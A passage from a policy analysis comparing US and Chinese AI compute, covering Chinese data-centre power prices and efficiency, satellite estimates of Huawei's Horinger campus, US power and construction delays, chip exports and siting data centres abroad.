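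Electricity in Ulanqab costs 0.30 to 0.35 yuan per kilowatt-hour, or $44 to $52 per megawatt-hour, compared with roughly $80 for American industry. *Ulanqab Turns Into China's Top AI Data Center Hub* reports an Alibaba Cloud executive's claim that a data centre there could save 5 billion yuan a year. Caixin Global applies that figure to a 1 GW site, which would use 8.8 billion kilowatt-hours a year. For the saving to be that large, electricity elsewhere would have to cost about 0.9 yuan per kilowatt-hour. Large industrial users rarely pay that much even in eastern China, so the claimed saving is probably too high.

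New data centres in the hubs must get more than 80% of their annual electricity from renewable sources, according to The Star's *China is building an AI future far from its biggest cities* (2026). They can meet this rule by buying green certificates or connecting directly to a wind or solar farm. Because the rule covers a whole year, a site can still run on coal power on a windless night. China's energy plan for 2026–30 promotes direct connections. In *Are Data Centers the Solution to China’s Renewables Excess Capacity?*, Ma (2026) thinks Beijing wants data centres to absorb wind and solar power that the grid now wastes.

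Local governments also offer discounts that cut some large data centres' energy bills by up to half, according to a Financial Times report relayed in Reuters' *China Offers Tech Giants Cheap Power to Boost Domestic AI Chips* (2025). The discounts apply only to sites with Chinese chips, which are 30–50% less power-efficient than Nvidia's H20, according to the same report as quoted by Wccftech. Such chips need 1.4 to 2 times as much electricity for the same work, so halving the bill offsets all of the extra electricity cost.

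Chinese companies also build data centres quickly. Everlyn and colleagues report that these companies routinely deliver 100 MW data centres in under 12 months, with few protests or labour shortages to slow them. They often assemble the buildings from factory-made modules. However, large projects now need national approval before construction, because the central government wants to prevent speculative and duplicate building.

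Satellite images show slower progress at China's big AI campuses. At the data-centre company VNET's campus in Ulanqab, the first building opened 15 months after land clearing began, and 221 MW was running after 20 months (Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026)). Crusoe opened its first 200 MW in Abilene in 15 months. At Colossus 2, xAI went from clearing land to 946 MW in under 16 months, though it started next to an existing building. The fastest American AI sites go up at least as quickly as these Chinese ones. China's advantage is that an ordinary project is much less likely to wait years for permission or power.

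### Empty halls and full ones

Irene and Nick argue that the programme has moved much less computing west than its slogan suggests. In a 2025 official ranking of provinces by the chips located in them, the top three were Hebei, Guangdong and Jiangsu, all on the east coast. BloombergNEF's figures, reported by The Star, give a different impression because they cover data centres that are planned or under construction. More than half of these are in the north and northwest, which BloombergNEF expects to have more computing capacity than any other region by 2028. Much of the shift comes from training, which can be done far from users.

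Remote sites have other drawbacks. In 2021, 87.5% of China's data-centre workers were in the north, east and south of the country. Many western areas also lack fibre-optic cables for moving large volumes of data, according to The Strategist's *Abundant electricity isn't enough*. Cheap power offsets these drawbacks only modestly, because electricity is about 5% of a 400 MW site's total cost over three years, ChinaTalk estimates.

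Local officials who wanted investment built AI computing centres anyway. China had nearly 150 operating in late 2024 and almost 400 more planned or under construction. Irene and Nick describe one, 20 km outside a western city, that had filled fewer than half of its racks and was using less than 30% of its installed servers' capacity, so it was doing less than 15% of the work it had room for. The central government now wants every data centre to reach at least 60% utilisation and has told cities whose existing centres run below 50% not to build large new ones.

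Electricity is not plentiful everywhere in China. The Star reports that in some areas the grid connection takes longer to build than the data centre. Some wind and solar farms in western China still have to discard more than 30% of their output.

Another problem is the mixture of chips. Huawei's data centre in Wuhu, in eastern China, holds an estimated 173,000 chips of four types, including 84,000 Nvidia H20s, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* (2026). Programmers often have to rewrite software tuned for one type before it runs well on another. A training run that combined them would also tend to run at the speed of the slowest type, so such a site works more like several small clusters than one large one.

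Everlyn and colleagues accept that vacancy in China's data centres is high, but they call the belief that the centres are empty a lazy assumption. They say vacancy is high because landlords built many halls for ordinary business servers, while AI companies need a different kind of building. An AI server can use more than ten times as much power in the same space as an average server, so an old hall can stand half empty while a nearby AI lab runs out of room.

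There is good evidence of strong demand. ByteDance alone occupies about a fifth of China's data-centre capacity, or roughly 5 GW. Two US-listed landlords, GDS and VNET, signed 1.3 GW of large orders in the first half of 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Z.ai powers up 1GW AI data center built entirely on Chinese chips* reports that the AI lab Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers after launching its Kimi K3 model, to save compute for existing ones. SemiAnalysis sells the database behind its article, so it gains if the Chinese market looks important. However, the worst stories about idle centres date from 2024 and early 2025, before much of this demand arrived. Most of the empty space is probably in the wrong place or of the wrong kind for AI, so it is poor evidence that China has many good AI chips standing idle.

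### Counting chips from space at Horinger

Huawei's campus in Horinger, also in Inner Mongolia, is one of China's largest AI data centres. In November 2026 Cottier estimated its compute from satellite images.

1. **Find the AI buildings.** The campus has three zones of nearly identical three-storey buildings. Those in the North zone have few cooling units or none, so they are unlikely to hold powerful AI chips. Four finished buildings in the other two zones have dense cooling equipment.
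2. **Estimate the power.** Nearly all the electricity that a chip uses turns into heat, which the cooling equipment has to remove. The type, size and number of cooling units on the four buildings imply that they can support 286 MW of IT power.
3. **Check which buildings are running.** One image shows water vapour above a cooling tower. Others show coloured "ghosts" around the fans, which means the fans were turning. Three of the four buildings showed signs of operation.
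4. **Work out the chips.** Cottier assumed that Huawei installs chips about four months after selling them, and matched each building's opening date to what Huawei was selling at the time. The result was about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs, worth 81,000 H100e.

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) gives several power figures for the campus, which differ in which buildings they cover and whether they assume full racks. About 76% of the racks in the surrounding development area are reportedly occupied.

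| IT power | Buildings | Racks in use |
|---|---|---|
| 286 MW | The four finished AI buildings | All |
| 170 MW | The three already operating | 76% |
| 216 MW | All four, once the last opens in late December 2026 | 76% |
| 351 MW | Those four and a fifth, due in early 2028 | 76% |

Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) puts the American site at 1,112,000 H100e and 946 MW. Horinger has 18% of that power and gets 41% as much compute from each megawatt, so it has about 7% of the compute. It has about a quarter as many chips as the 440,000 at Colossus 2, and each does 28% as much computing, which also gives about 7%. Epoch AI has since raised its figure for Colossus 2 to 1,475,000 H100e, which lowers Horinger's share to 5.5%, though Horinger's fourth building would bring it back to 7%.

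These estimates are rough, and the type of chip is especially hard to judge from above. On 6 November Epoch AI cut its estimate for Wuhu from 97,000 to 53,000 H100e after revising the mix of chips there, while its power estimate barely changed. The 90% range for Horinger is 36,000 to 141,000 H100e, or 3% to 13% of the August figure for Colossus 2. Even the top of that range is far below the capacity of the leading American sites. According to Epoch AI, the largest data centre in the world in August 2024 was Google's in Papillion, Nebraska, with about 80,000 H100e.

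Huawei had sold 907,000 Ascend 910Cs by the end of March 2026. At 0.76 H100 equivalents (H100e) each, they add up to 690,000 H100e, so even if they were all in one place, they would have 62% of Colossus 2's computing power.

### How much more electricity Chinese chips need

Dividing each site's IT power by its compute gives the electricity needed per H100e.

| Site | Main chips | Compute (H100e) | IT power | Power per H100e |
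|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate Abilene | Nvidia GB200 and B300 | 1,019,000 | 824 MW | 0.81 kW |
| Colossus 2 | Nvidia B200 and B300 | 1,112,000 | 946 MW | 0.85 kW |
| VNET Bayin Ulanqab | Huawei 910C | 123,000 | 221 MW | 1.8 kW |
| Huawei Horinger | Huawei 910C | 81,000 | 170 MW | 2.1 kW |
| Huawei Wuhu | Nvidia H20 and three Huawei types | 53,000 | 197 MW | 3.7 kW |

Horinger uses about 2.5 times as much power as Colossus 2 for the same rated computing. Wuhu's figure makes it look weaker than it is, because its H20 chips rate low in H100 equivalents but are good at inference.

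Epoch AI estimated the number of chips at Horinger by assuming how much power each one uses, so the Horinger figure is not an independent measurement of efficiency. Other sources support it, though. *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025) compares Huawei's system of 384 linked 910Cs with Nvidia's 72-chip GB200 rack. Huawei's system does more computing in total but uses 4.1 times as much power, or 2.5 times as much per operation. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* puts the power use of 16,000 Ascend chips at about 23 MW, which works out to 1.9 kW per H100e.

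The power penalty is smaller for inference, where memory bandwidth often matters more than arithmetic speed. Patel and his colleagues found that Huawei's system uses 1.9 times as much power as Nvidia's for the same memory bandwidth.

The efficiency gap will probably widen. The building due at Horinger in 2028 would use Huawei's newer Ascend 950DT and add 135 MW but only 37,000 H100e, or about 3.6 kW per H100e. (The H100e figure doesn't count the chip's extra speed on 4-bit numbers.) Nvidia's Rubin system needs about 0.4 kW of IT power per H100e. If both figures hold, a Chinese site with the newer chips would need roughly nine times as much electricity as an American site using Rubin for the same computing power.

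### The power needed to match American compute

Suppose China could get as many Ascend 910Cs as it wanted. The United States has about 36 million H100e and China has 3.5 to 5 million, so China would need enough 910Cs to add 31 to 32.5 million H100e to match the United States.

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| IT power at 2.1 kW per H100e | 65–68 GW |
| Total power, at a PUE of 1.2 to 1.4 | 78–96 GW |
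| Energy per year, at 80% of full power on average | 550–670 TWh |

China could supply this much electricity. The power plants it completed in 2025 left a surplus of about 520 TWh a year after that year's growth in demand, so slightly more than one year's surplus would be enough. China could also spare about 190 GW at peak demand, twice what the new data centres would need. The total would still exceed forecasts of what all of China's data centres will use in 2030, which are 329 TWh from BloombergNEF and 479 TWh from Wood Mackenzie.

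Chip production is the obstacle. The same 31 to 32.5 million H100e would take 41 to 43 million Ascend 910Cs, but Huawei will make about 1.5 million AI chips of all types this year, equivalent to 880,000 H100e. At that rate, it would need at least 35 years to make enough.

The extra electricity isn't very expensive either. With a PUE of 1.2 and an average load of 80%, a site like Horinger paying Ulanqab's prices would spend 9 to 10 cents on electricity per H100e-hour. An American site paying $80 per megawatt-hour would spend 6 or 7 cents. China's lower electricity prices offset much of its chips' inefficiency, and a further 50% discount would more than make up the difference. For the same computing power, the chips themselves cost a Chinese buyer more. Epoch AI assumes prices of about $20,000 for an Ascend 950DT and $40,000 for Nvidia's B300, which gives Nvidia's chip 3.4 times as much 4-bit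 computing per dollar.

Electricity can make up for inefficient chips but not for a shortage of them. Cheap power allows Huawei to link 384 weak chips where Nvidia links 72 strong ones, and it lets owners run old chips for longer. In both cases, someone still has to make the chips. Patel and colleagues wrote in April 2025 that China is short of silicon rather than power.

Even if China had unlimited chips, electricity would eventually become a problem. If the American stock grows to 90 million H100e in 2027, matching it with 910Cs would take another 210 to 250 GW, more than China can now spare at peak times.

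### When more electricity would help

Abundant power helps a country most when it suddenly receives many chips. At the earlier figure of about 700,000 H100s per gigawatt, three million imported H200s would need a little over 4 GW. China could probably connect them much sooner than the United States could. Its electricity surplus therefore makes each exported or smuggled chip more useful, which strengthens the case for export controls if the aim is to preserve the lead.

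A much larger Chinese chip industry would also change how far electricity makes up for weaker chips. If Huawei makes 12 to 18 million H100e in 2030, which is the optimistic case, each year's output would need 30 to 53 GW at Horinger's efficiency, or 50 to 90 GW at the efficiency projected for the 950DT. Few other countries could meet that much new demand every year. Money alone won't build such an industry quickly. Tom's Hardware reports that Beijing is drafting a plan to spend about $295 billion over five years on AI data centres, with at least 80% of the technology from Chinese suppliers, but that the SMIC production line that would make many of the chips is already running at over 93% of capacity.

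China could gain some compute sooner by using its existing chips more fully. A centre that raised its utilisation from 30% to 60% would do twice as much work with the same chips. Better fibre links and software that runs on several types of chip would help. Nobody has published a reliable count of the chips in underused centres, so the possible gain is unknown. Many of those chips are probably older models.

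A long power shortage in the United States would also narrow the gap by leaving American chips idle, but it would not give Chinese labs any more compute.

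## Finding which limit binds and which measures widen the lead

A power shortage in the United States narrows the country's compute lead over China only if chips are ready before the sites that would run them. Chips, power and local approval each hold back some American projects, but only one of them binds a given project at a time, meaning that only easing that one would add compute. For example, a developer in Virginia may be waiting for a substation while another in Texas is waiting for Nvidia chips.

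### Signs of a chip shortage and of a power shortage

| Sign | If chips are the limit | If power or buildings are the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Idle equipment | Powered halls stand empty | Chips sit in storage |
| Chip orders | Buyers queue and bid up prices | Buyers postpone deliveries |
| Completion dates | Sites finish on time but fill slowly | Sites finish late |
| Price of a powered site | Close to the cost of building one | Far above it |

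A shortage of approvals produces the same signs as a shortage of power, so the only way to tell them apart is to find out why a site is late. High rental prices for chips are consistent with either shortage, because both make chips in operation scarce.

**Idle equipment.** Phillips-Robins and colleagues quote Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, as saying that the company's biggest problem was power and "not a compute glut". This is only one executive's remark, and nobody has published a count of American chips in storage. Most of the problem might not show up in such a count, because chips usually arrive at the end of construction and a company whose site is late can often postpone delivery. Phillips-Robins and colleagues expect more chips to end up in warehouses as buyers sign longer contracts with fixed delivery dates.

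Only 1.4% of the 10.9 GW of data-centre capacity held by landlords in the main American markets was vacant in the first half of 2026, according to figures from the property firm CBRE reported by Vincent (2026). That vacant capacity, about 150 MW, is enough for at most 300,000 H100e, and American buyers may receive 54 million H100e next year.

Chips were still scarce in 2026. The big memory makers had sold their whole year's production, and Nvidia expected to fall short of demand through 2027. But supply is growing quickly. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom's shipments of Google's TPUs doubled between the second and third quarters, to the equivalent of 2 million H100s. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that the world's capacity to run models grows about 3.4-fold a year, while the number of tokens (pieces of text) that users want processed grows about tenfold. The demand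 figure relies on rough proxies such as Google's traffic, but it suggests that chips are unlikely to stand idle for lack of customers.

The United States acquired 78% of new AI compute in the first half of 2026, up from an average of 72% since 2022, according to Epoch AI's customs data, reported in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026). If American sites had run out of room, chips would be going elsewhere and the American share would be falling. However, customs records don't show whether the chips have been switched on.

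**Completion dates.** A JPMorgan analysis of data-centre capacity planned for completion in 2027 is the best evidence of a shortage of sites. It found that more than 60% was not yet under construction and another 7% was running late, according to a Wall Street Journal extract in C3's *America’s Data Center Build-Out Is Falling Way Behind Schedule*. That leaves at most a third under construction and on time. The Journal blames supply-chain backlogs, permitting fights and a lack of available power. Patrizio (2026), in *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026*, reported in July that as much as half of this year's planned capacity could be late too.

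A project that hasn't started construction isn't necessarily late. Crusoe opened the first phase at Abilene in 15 months, so a site where work hadn't begun by the summer of 2026 could still open before the end of 2027. A site where work still hasn't begun would have to be built faster than Abilene's first phase to meet that date. Some of the unstarted projects were never serious. People in the industry told Phillips-Robins and colleagues that two-thirds of data-centre power requests "vanish" once utilities ask for money.

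Morgan Stanley expects a much smaller delay. In November it estimated that about 5 GW of data center capacity due in 2028 might open in 2029, according to EconoTimes' *Morgan Stanley Sees Five Gigawatts of U.S. Data Center Capacity Moving* (2026). The bank had earlier projected that developers would be 32 GW short of power in 2028, about a third of what they need, even after counting gas turbines, fuel cells and nuclear plants. The two estimates measure different things, but if the shortfall is anywhere near 32 GW, far more than 5 GW will open late, unless many of the planned projects were never going to be built.

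**Price of powered sites.** Developers rarely disclose what they pay for land with a power connection, but their purchases of gas generators, which produce more expensive electricity than the grid, suggest that they would pay a lot. A Wall Street analyst also told Phillips-Robins and colleagues that "power rules everything right now".

The evidence fits the view that chips were the main national limit on compute until mid-2026 and that the limit is now shifting towards power and construction. That shift will probably be clear by late 2027, although a setback in chip production could delay it. Local approval already affects where companies build, but it should take longer to affect total national compute, because most of the projects that towns rejected in 2026 would have opened in 2028 or later.

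### What a year's delay costs the owner

The Carnegie model, which Phillips-Robins and colleagues published in June 2026, puts a price on delay for one imaginary 100 MW site. The site holds Nvidia GB200 chips, and a large cloud company pays for it out of its own cash. The calculation goes roughly like this:

1. Add up the cost of the building, its electrical and cooling equipment, and the chips, which the owner replaces every four years.
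2. Estimate revenue. Each GPU initially earns $10 an hour and is busy 70% of the time, and its price falls as newer chips appear.
3. Subtract electricity, maintenance, staff and taxes to get the cash flow for each of twelve years.
4. Add a value for the site at the end, equal to eight times its average yearly earnings before interest, tax and depreciation.
5. Discount everything at about 6% a year after inflation, since money that arrives later is worth less.

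The model does this once for a site that runs on gas until the grid connection is ready and once for a site that waits for the grid, then averages the two. The American site comes out at roughly $10 billion. Phillips-Robins and colleagues then change one input at a time:

| Change | Loss in value |
|---|---|
| Opening 6 months late | $353 million |
| Opening 12 months late | $543 million |
| Opening 18 months late | $877 million |
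| Electricity price rises 50% | $221 million |
| Electricity price doubles | $441 million |

In the model, a year's delay costs a site that earns nearly $200 million a month only $543 million, because a late owner also buys its chips later, which postpones costs as well as revenue. The discount rate explains nearly all of the loss. Pushing $10 billion back by a year at 6% costs $10 billion × (1 − 1 ÷ 1.06), or $566 million. At a 12% discount rate, the same delay would take 10.7% of the site's value instead of 5.7%.

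The model therefore suits a rich company that hasn't yet paid for its chips, while a company that already has them loses more. At $30 billion of hardware per gigawatt, a 100 MW site holds about $3 billion of equipment, and leaving it in storage for one year of a four-year life would waste about $750 million. The model also leaves out the advantage an AI lab gains by training its next AI system before a rival does.

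Other weaknesses in the model could push the result either way. Because it discounts by whole years, a delay that moves chip purchases into the next year can look cheaper than a slightly shorter one. This is why a twelve-month delay costs less than twice as much as a six-month one. Revenue affects the site's value even more than time does, with a 5% rise in steady revenue adding 8.5%, or about $850 million. Time matters most among the factors a government can easily change, but a small mistake about demand would outweigh its effect.

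The model's 24-month American timeline deserves the same caution. Phillips-Robins and colleagues started from 20 American sites in Epoch AI's data, which took an average of 13 months with on-site power and 25 months with grid power. They raised these figures to 18 and 30 months, partly because grid queues have grown and Epoch AI may have picked unusually fast projects, then averaged the two to get 24. The timeline runs from a project's announcement or the start of construction until the first chips run, and reaching the full 100 MW takes another year. It excludes the earlier work of acquiring land and getting permission to use it, so it doesn't measure the delay a hostile county board causes.

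### Whether power stops growth or only delays it

CSIS's *The Rise of “Watt’s Law”* calls power "the significant binding constraint on AI progress". On this view, a country's AI output depends on how much electricity it can supply and how much useful work it gets from each joule.

Epoch AI's *Is almost everyone wrong about America’s AI power problem?* (2025) disagrees. It argues that American power supply stagnated because demand did, and that real electricity prices barely moved for twenty years, which is hard to explain if the country had wanted more power and failed to build it. Now that demand is rising, Epoch AI thinks the United States can find the 100 GW that AI might need by 2030:

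- The big turbine makers plan to produce well over 200 GW by then.
- Solar installations at the 2024 rate would add 200 GW in five years, worth about 40 GW of steady supply.
- Data centres that cut their use at peak times could draw 76 to 126 GW from the existing grid.

Chips cost about ten times as much as power at a leading site, so companies that can afford the chips will pay extra for power. Epoch AI concludes that power shortages will delay construction by months, not years.

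The gas figure counts turbines for the whole world. American buyers provide 20–40% of the three makers' revenue, and the same share of 200 GW is 40 to 80 GW, some of which factories and households will want. Even so, the three sources together exceed 100 GW, so the argument holds for 2030. It is weaker for 2027, when American companies may need 27 GW in a single year and on-site plants may supply only 5 to 13 GW in total. Epoch AI also wrote before the local bans and moratoria of 2026, and being willing to pay for power doesn't help a company that can't get a site.

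So far, events have mostly supported Epoch AI. American compute kept growing through the first half of 2026, and on-site gas generation let developers get power without relying on the grid. But a delay of "months" can matter a great deal to a country trying to keep a lead. If American compute grows 2.5-fold a year and every data center opens six months late, the country has 37% less compute at any given time than it would have had without the delay.

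### Comparing late data centres with chip exports

A delay at home and a chip sale to China both reduce the ratio of American to Chinese compute, so one formula can compare them. For the end of 2027:

US lead = 36 × g^(1 − d) ÷ (C + E)

Here 36 is today's American stock in millions of H100e, *g* is its yearly growth factor and *d* is the delay in years. *C* is the stock China would have without the sales, and *E* is the number of H200s it buys, in millions. The calculation makes these assumptions:

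- All of today's chips are running in both countries.
- China has 3.5 to 5 million H100e now and gains 1.7 million in 2027 from its own factories and smugglers, so *C* is 5.2 to 6.7.
- China can power new chips as soon as they arrive.
- A delay pushes back every American site equally, and none of the compute moves abroad.
- Each H200 counts as one H100e and takes nothing from American buyers. (Counting the lost memory would barely change the ratio.)

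The table uses a central growth rate of 2.5, Epoch AI's figure for growth in quarterly compute sales, and a slower rate of 2. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, estimates that the total stock of compute has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022.

| US lead at the end of 2027 | g = 2 | g = 2.5 | g = 3.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No delay, no H200 sales | 11–14 to 1 | 13–17 to 1 | 18–23 to 1 |
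| One million H200s sold | 9–12 to 1 | 12–15 to 1 | 15–19 to 1 |
| Three million H200s sold | 7–9 to 1 | 9–11 to 1 | 12–14 to 1 |
| US sites six months late | 8–10 to 1 | 8–11 to 1 | 10–13 to 1 |
| US sites twelve months late | 5–7 to 1 | 5–7 to 1 | 5–7 to 1 |

In the central case, a six-month nationwide delay reduces the lead about as much as selling China three million H200s. A twelve-month delay reduces it considerably more, leaving it below today's seven to ten. The faster American compute grows, the more a delay reduces the lead compared with a sale.

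A uniform national delay is unrealistic, but delays to individual projects could reduce the lead as much as the three million H200s would if 28 to 33 million H100e of American compute, or 52–61% of the year's additions, missed the end of 2027. On the most pessimistic reading of JPMorgan's figures, in which all capacity that is unstarted or late misses that date, two-thirds of the additions would slip and the lead would be 8 to 10 to one. Published estimates might not show this because they count chips on delivery. The published ratio could be 15 to one while the ratio of running chips was 9 to one.

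The effects also last for different lengths of time. Suppose American growth stays at 2.5-fold in 2028 and China adds another 1.7 million H100e. The lead at the end of 2028 would then be:

- 27–33 to one if nothing goes wrong, or if American builders have a late 2027 but catch up
- 20–23 to one if China bought three million H200s in 2027
- 17–21 to one if American builders remain six months behind

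A construction delay does no lasting harm to the ratio of US to Chinese compute if builders later make it up, whereas chips exported to China keep running there for years. But a six-month delay that builders never make up harms the ratio more than the chip sale does.

Neither extreme is likely next year. Beijing has blocked most of the H200s China could have imported, and Morgan Stanley's 5 GW would support only about 10 million H100e. A shortfall in the national total might also take time to affect the leading AI labs. Epoch AI finds that they use only part of the world's compute, so they could keep growing for a while by taking a larger share.

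### What different measures would add

The same formula gives a rough value for policies that would take effect in 2027, measured in the central case.

| Measure | Added to the ratio | Added to the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Open 5 GW of US sites that would otherwise miss the year | 1.5–1.9 points | 10 million H100e |
| Block the sale of one million H200s that China would have bought | 1.7–2.8 points | 1 million H100e |
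| Stop all chip smuggling (600,000 H100e a year) | 1.3–2.3 points | 0.6 million H100e |

China's stock is so small that a few hundred thousand chips change the ratio a lot. Smuggling therefore matters a lot if the goal is a high ratio, for instance to stay ahead in research. If the goal is for AI to do more work in the American economy, power matters most, because opening 5 GW adds more than six times as much to the difference as the other two measures combined.

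These values are upper limits, because no enforcement agency will stop all smuggling, and opening 5 GW adds 10 million H100e only if there are chips to fill it. If chips are still the limit, a faster grid connection just moves them from one site to another. Measures that work within a year, such as flexible connections and on-site power, matter more for 2027 than the new limits on environmental lawsuits, which mostly help projects that will open later.

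Which limit binds also affects the Institute for Progress's argument that H200 exports take memory from American buyers. If those buyers have nowhere to plug in more chips, the exports do them little harm. An official can't consistently argue both that power is the only limit on American compute and that every exported chip deprives an American data centre of one. Even if power is the only limit, exports would still lower the ratio of American to Chinese compute, because China would gain the chips.

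### Compute that moves abroad

An American company that can't get power at home may build in Canada or the Persian Gulf instead. Phillips-Robins and colleagues ran their model for ten countries, and the United States came second to the United Arab Emirates (UAE), where projects take about 22 months. An extra year of delay would drop the United States to fifth, behind the UAE, Finland, Canada and India.

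Whether such a site counts towards the American lead depends on the rule for counting.

| Site | By location | By owner | By user |
|---|---|---|---|
| American-owned, in Canada, with American customers | No | Yes | Yes |
| American-owned, in the UAE, with local customers | No | Yes | No |
| UAE-owned, rented to an American lab | No | No | Yes |

Suppose developers can't open 5 GW of their planned American sites in 2027. If they wait, the US lead falls from 13–17:1 to 12–15:1, however compute is counted. If they build the same 5 GW abroad in time, the lead falls by the same amount when counted by location but doesn't change when counted by owner. On these figures, building abroad is at least as good as waiting, provided the developers keep control of the sites.

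The US and the host country each have some control over an American-owned data center abroad. The owner has to obey US law, and the US government can cut off replacement chips and technical support, so a site seized by the host would soon be outdated. But the host can tax the site, inspect it, require a local partner or restrict what happens to the data. In a crisis, it could also switch off the power. That risk is probably acceptable in Canada for ordinary research and commercial work. Military and intelligence agencies have more reason to want their systems in the US.

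American ownership doesn't keep out Chinese customers either. ChinaTalk argues that the US government can't enforce its existing rules without something like a know-your-customer scheme that requires cloud companies to check who is renting their chips.

War is a more immediate problem for data centres in the Gulf. In March 2026, Iran struck two Amazon data centres in the UAE and damaged another in Bahrain, and it has publicly threatened OpenAI's planned site in the UAE. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite one estimate that war insurance in the Gulf became nineteen times as expensive, reaching $5 million for $100 million of cover. In their model, a site in the UAE is normally worth 3.5% more than one in the United States. A war that caused a six-month delay would make it worth 1.7% less, and a longer war would make it worth 7.8% less.

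Gulf governments also have close ties to China, and their grids are small, generating a little over 800 TWh in total in 2023. Next year's American chips might use 190 TWh, almost a quarter of that, so the Gulf could take some of the overflow but not most of it.

Phillips-Robins and colleagues therefore propose a coalition of democracies, which would be a loose network rather than a treaty organisation. Members would speed up reviews of one another's investments, work together on critical minerals and other weak points in the supply chain, and share research on AI safety. They might also get easier access to advanced chips, as under the Biden administration's diffusion rule, but on terms they had helped negotiate. Canada could offer hydropower, northern Europe wind power and cool weather, and Australia solar power. Spreading data centres across several countries would also spare any one country's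 voters from having to accept all of them.

The proposal would help more in the 2030s than now. The European Union has less than 5% of the world's AI compute, and adding all of it to the American 72% would raise the lead from 7.2 times China's compute to at most 7.7 times. New sites in several allied countries would also take longer than American ones, averaging 34 months in Britain, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany. A site started in Germany today would open in mid-2030.

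Allied governments may also want compute so that they depend less on the United States. A German-owned data centre running a European model would strengthen the democratic side against China, which is what Phillips-Robins and colleagues care about most. But it would add nothing to a lead that Washington could direct, and American officials who want dominance for their own country may not think a stronger democratic side is worth sharing chips for.
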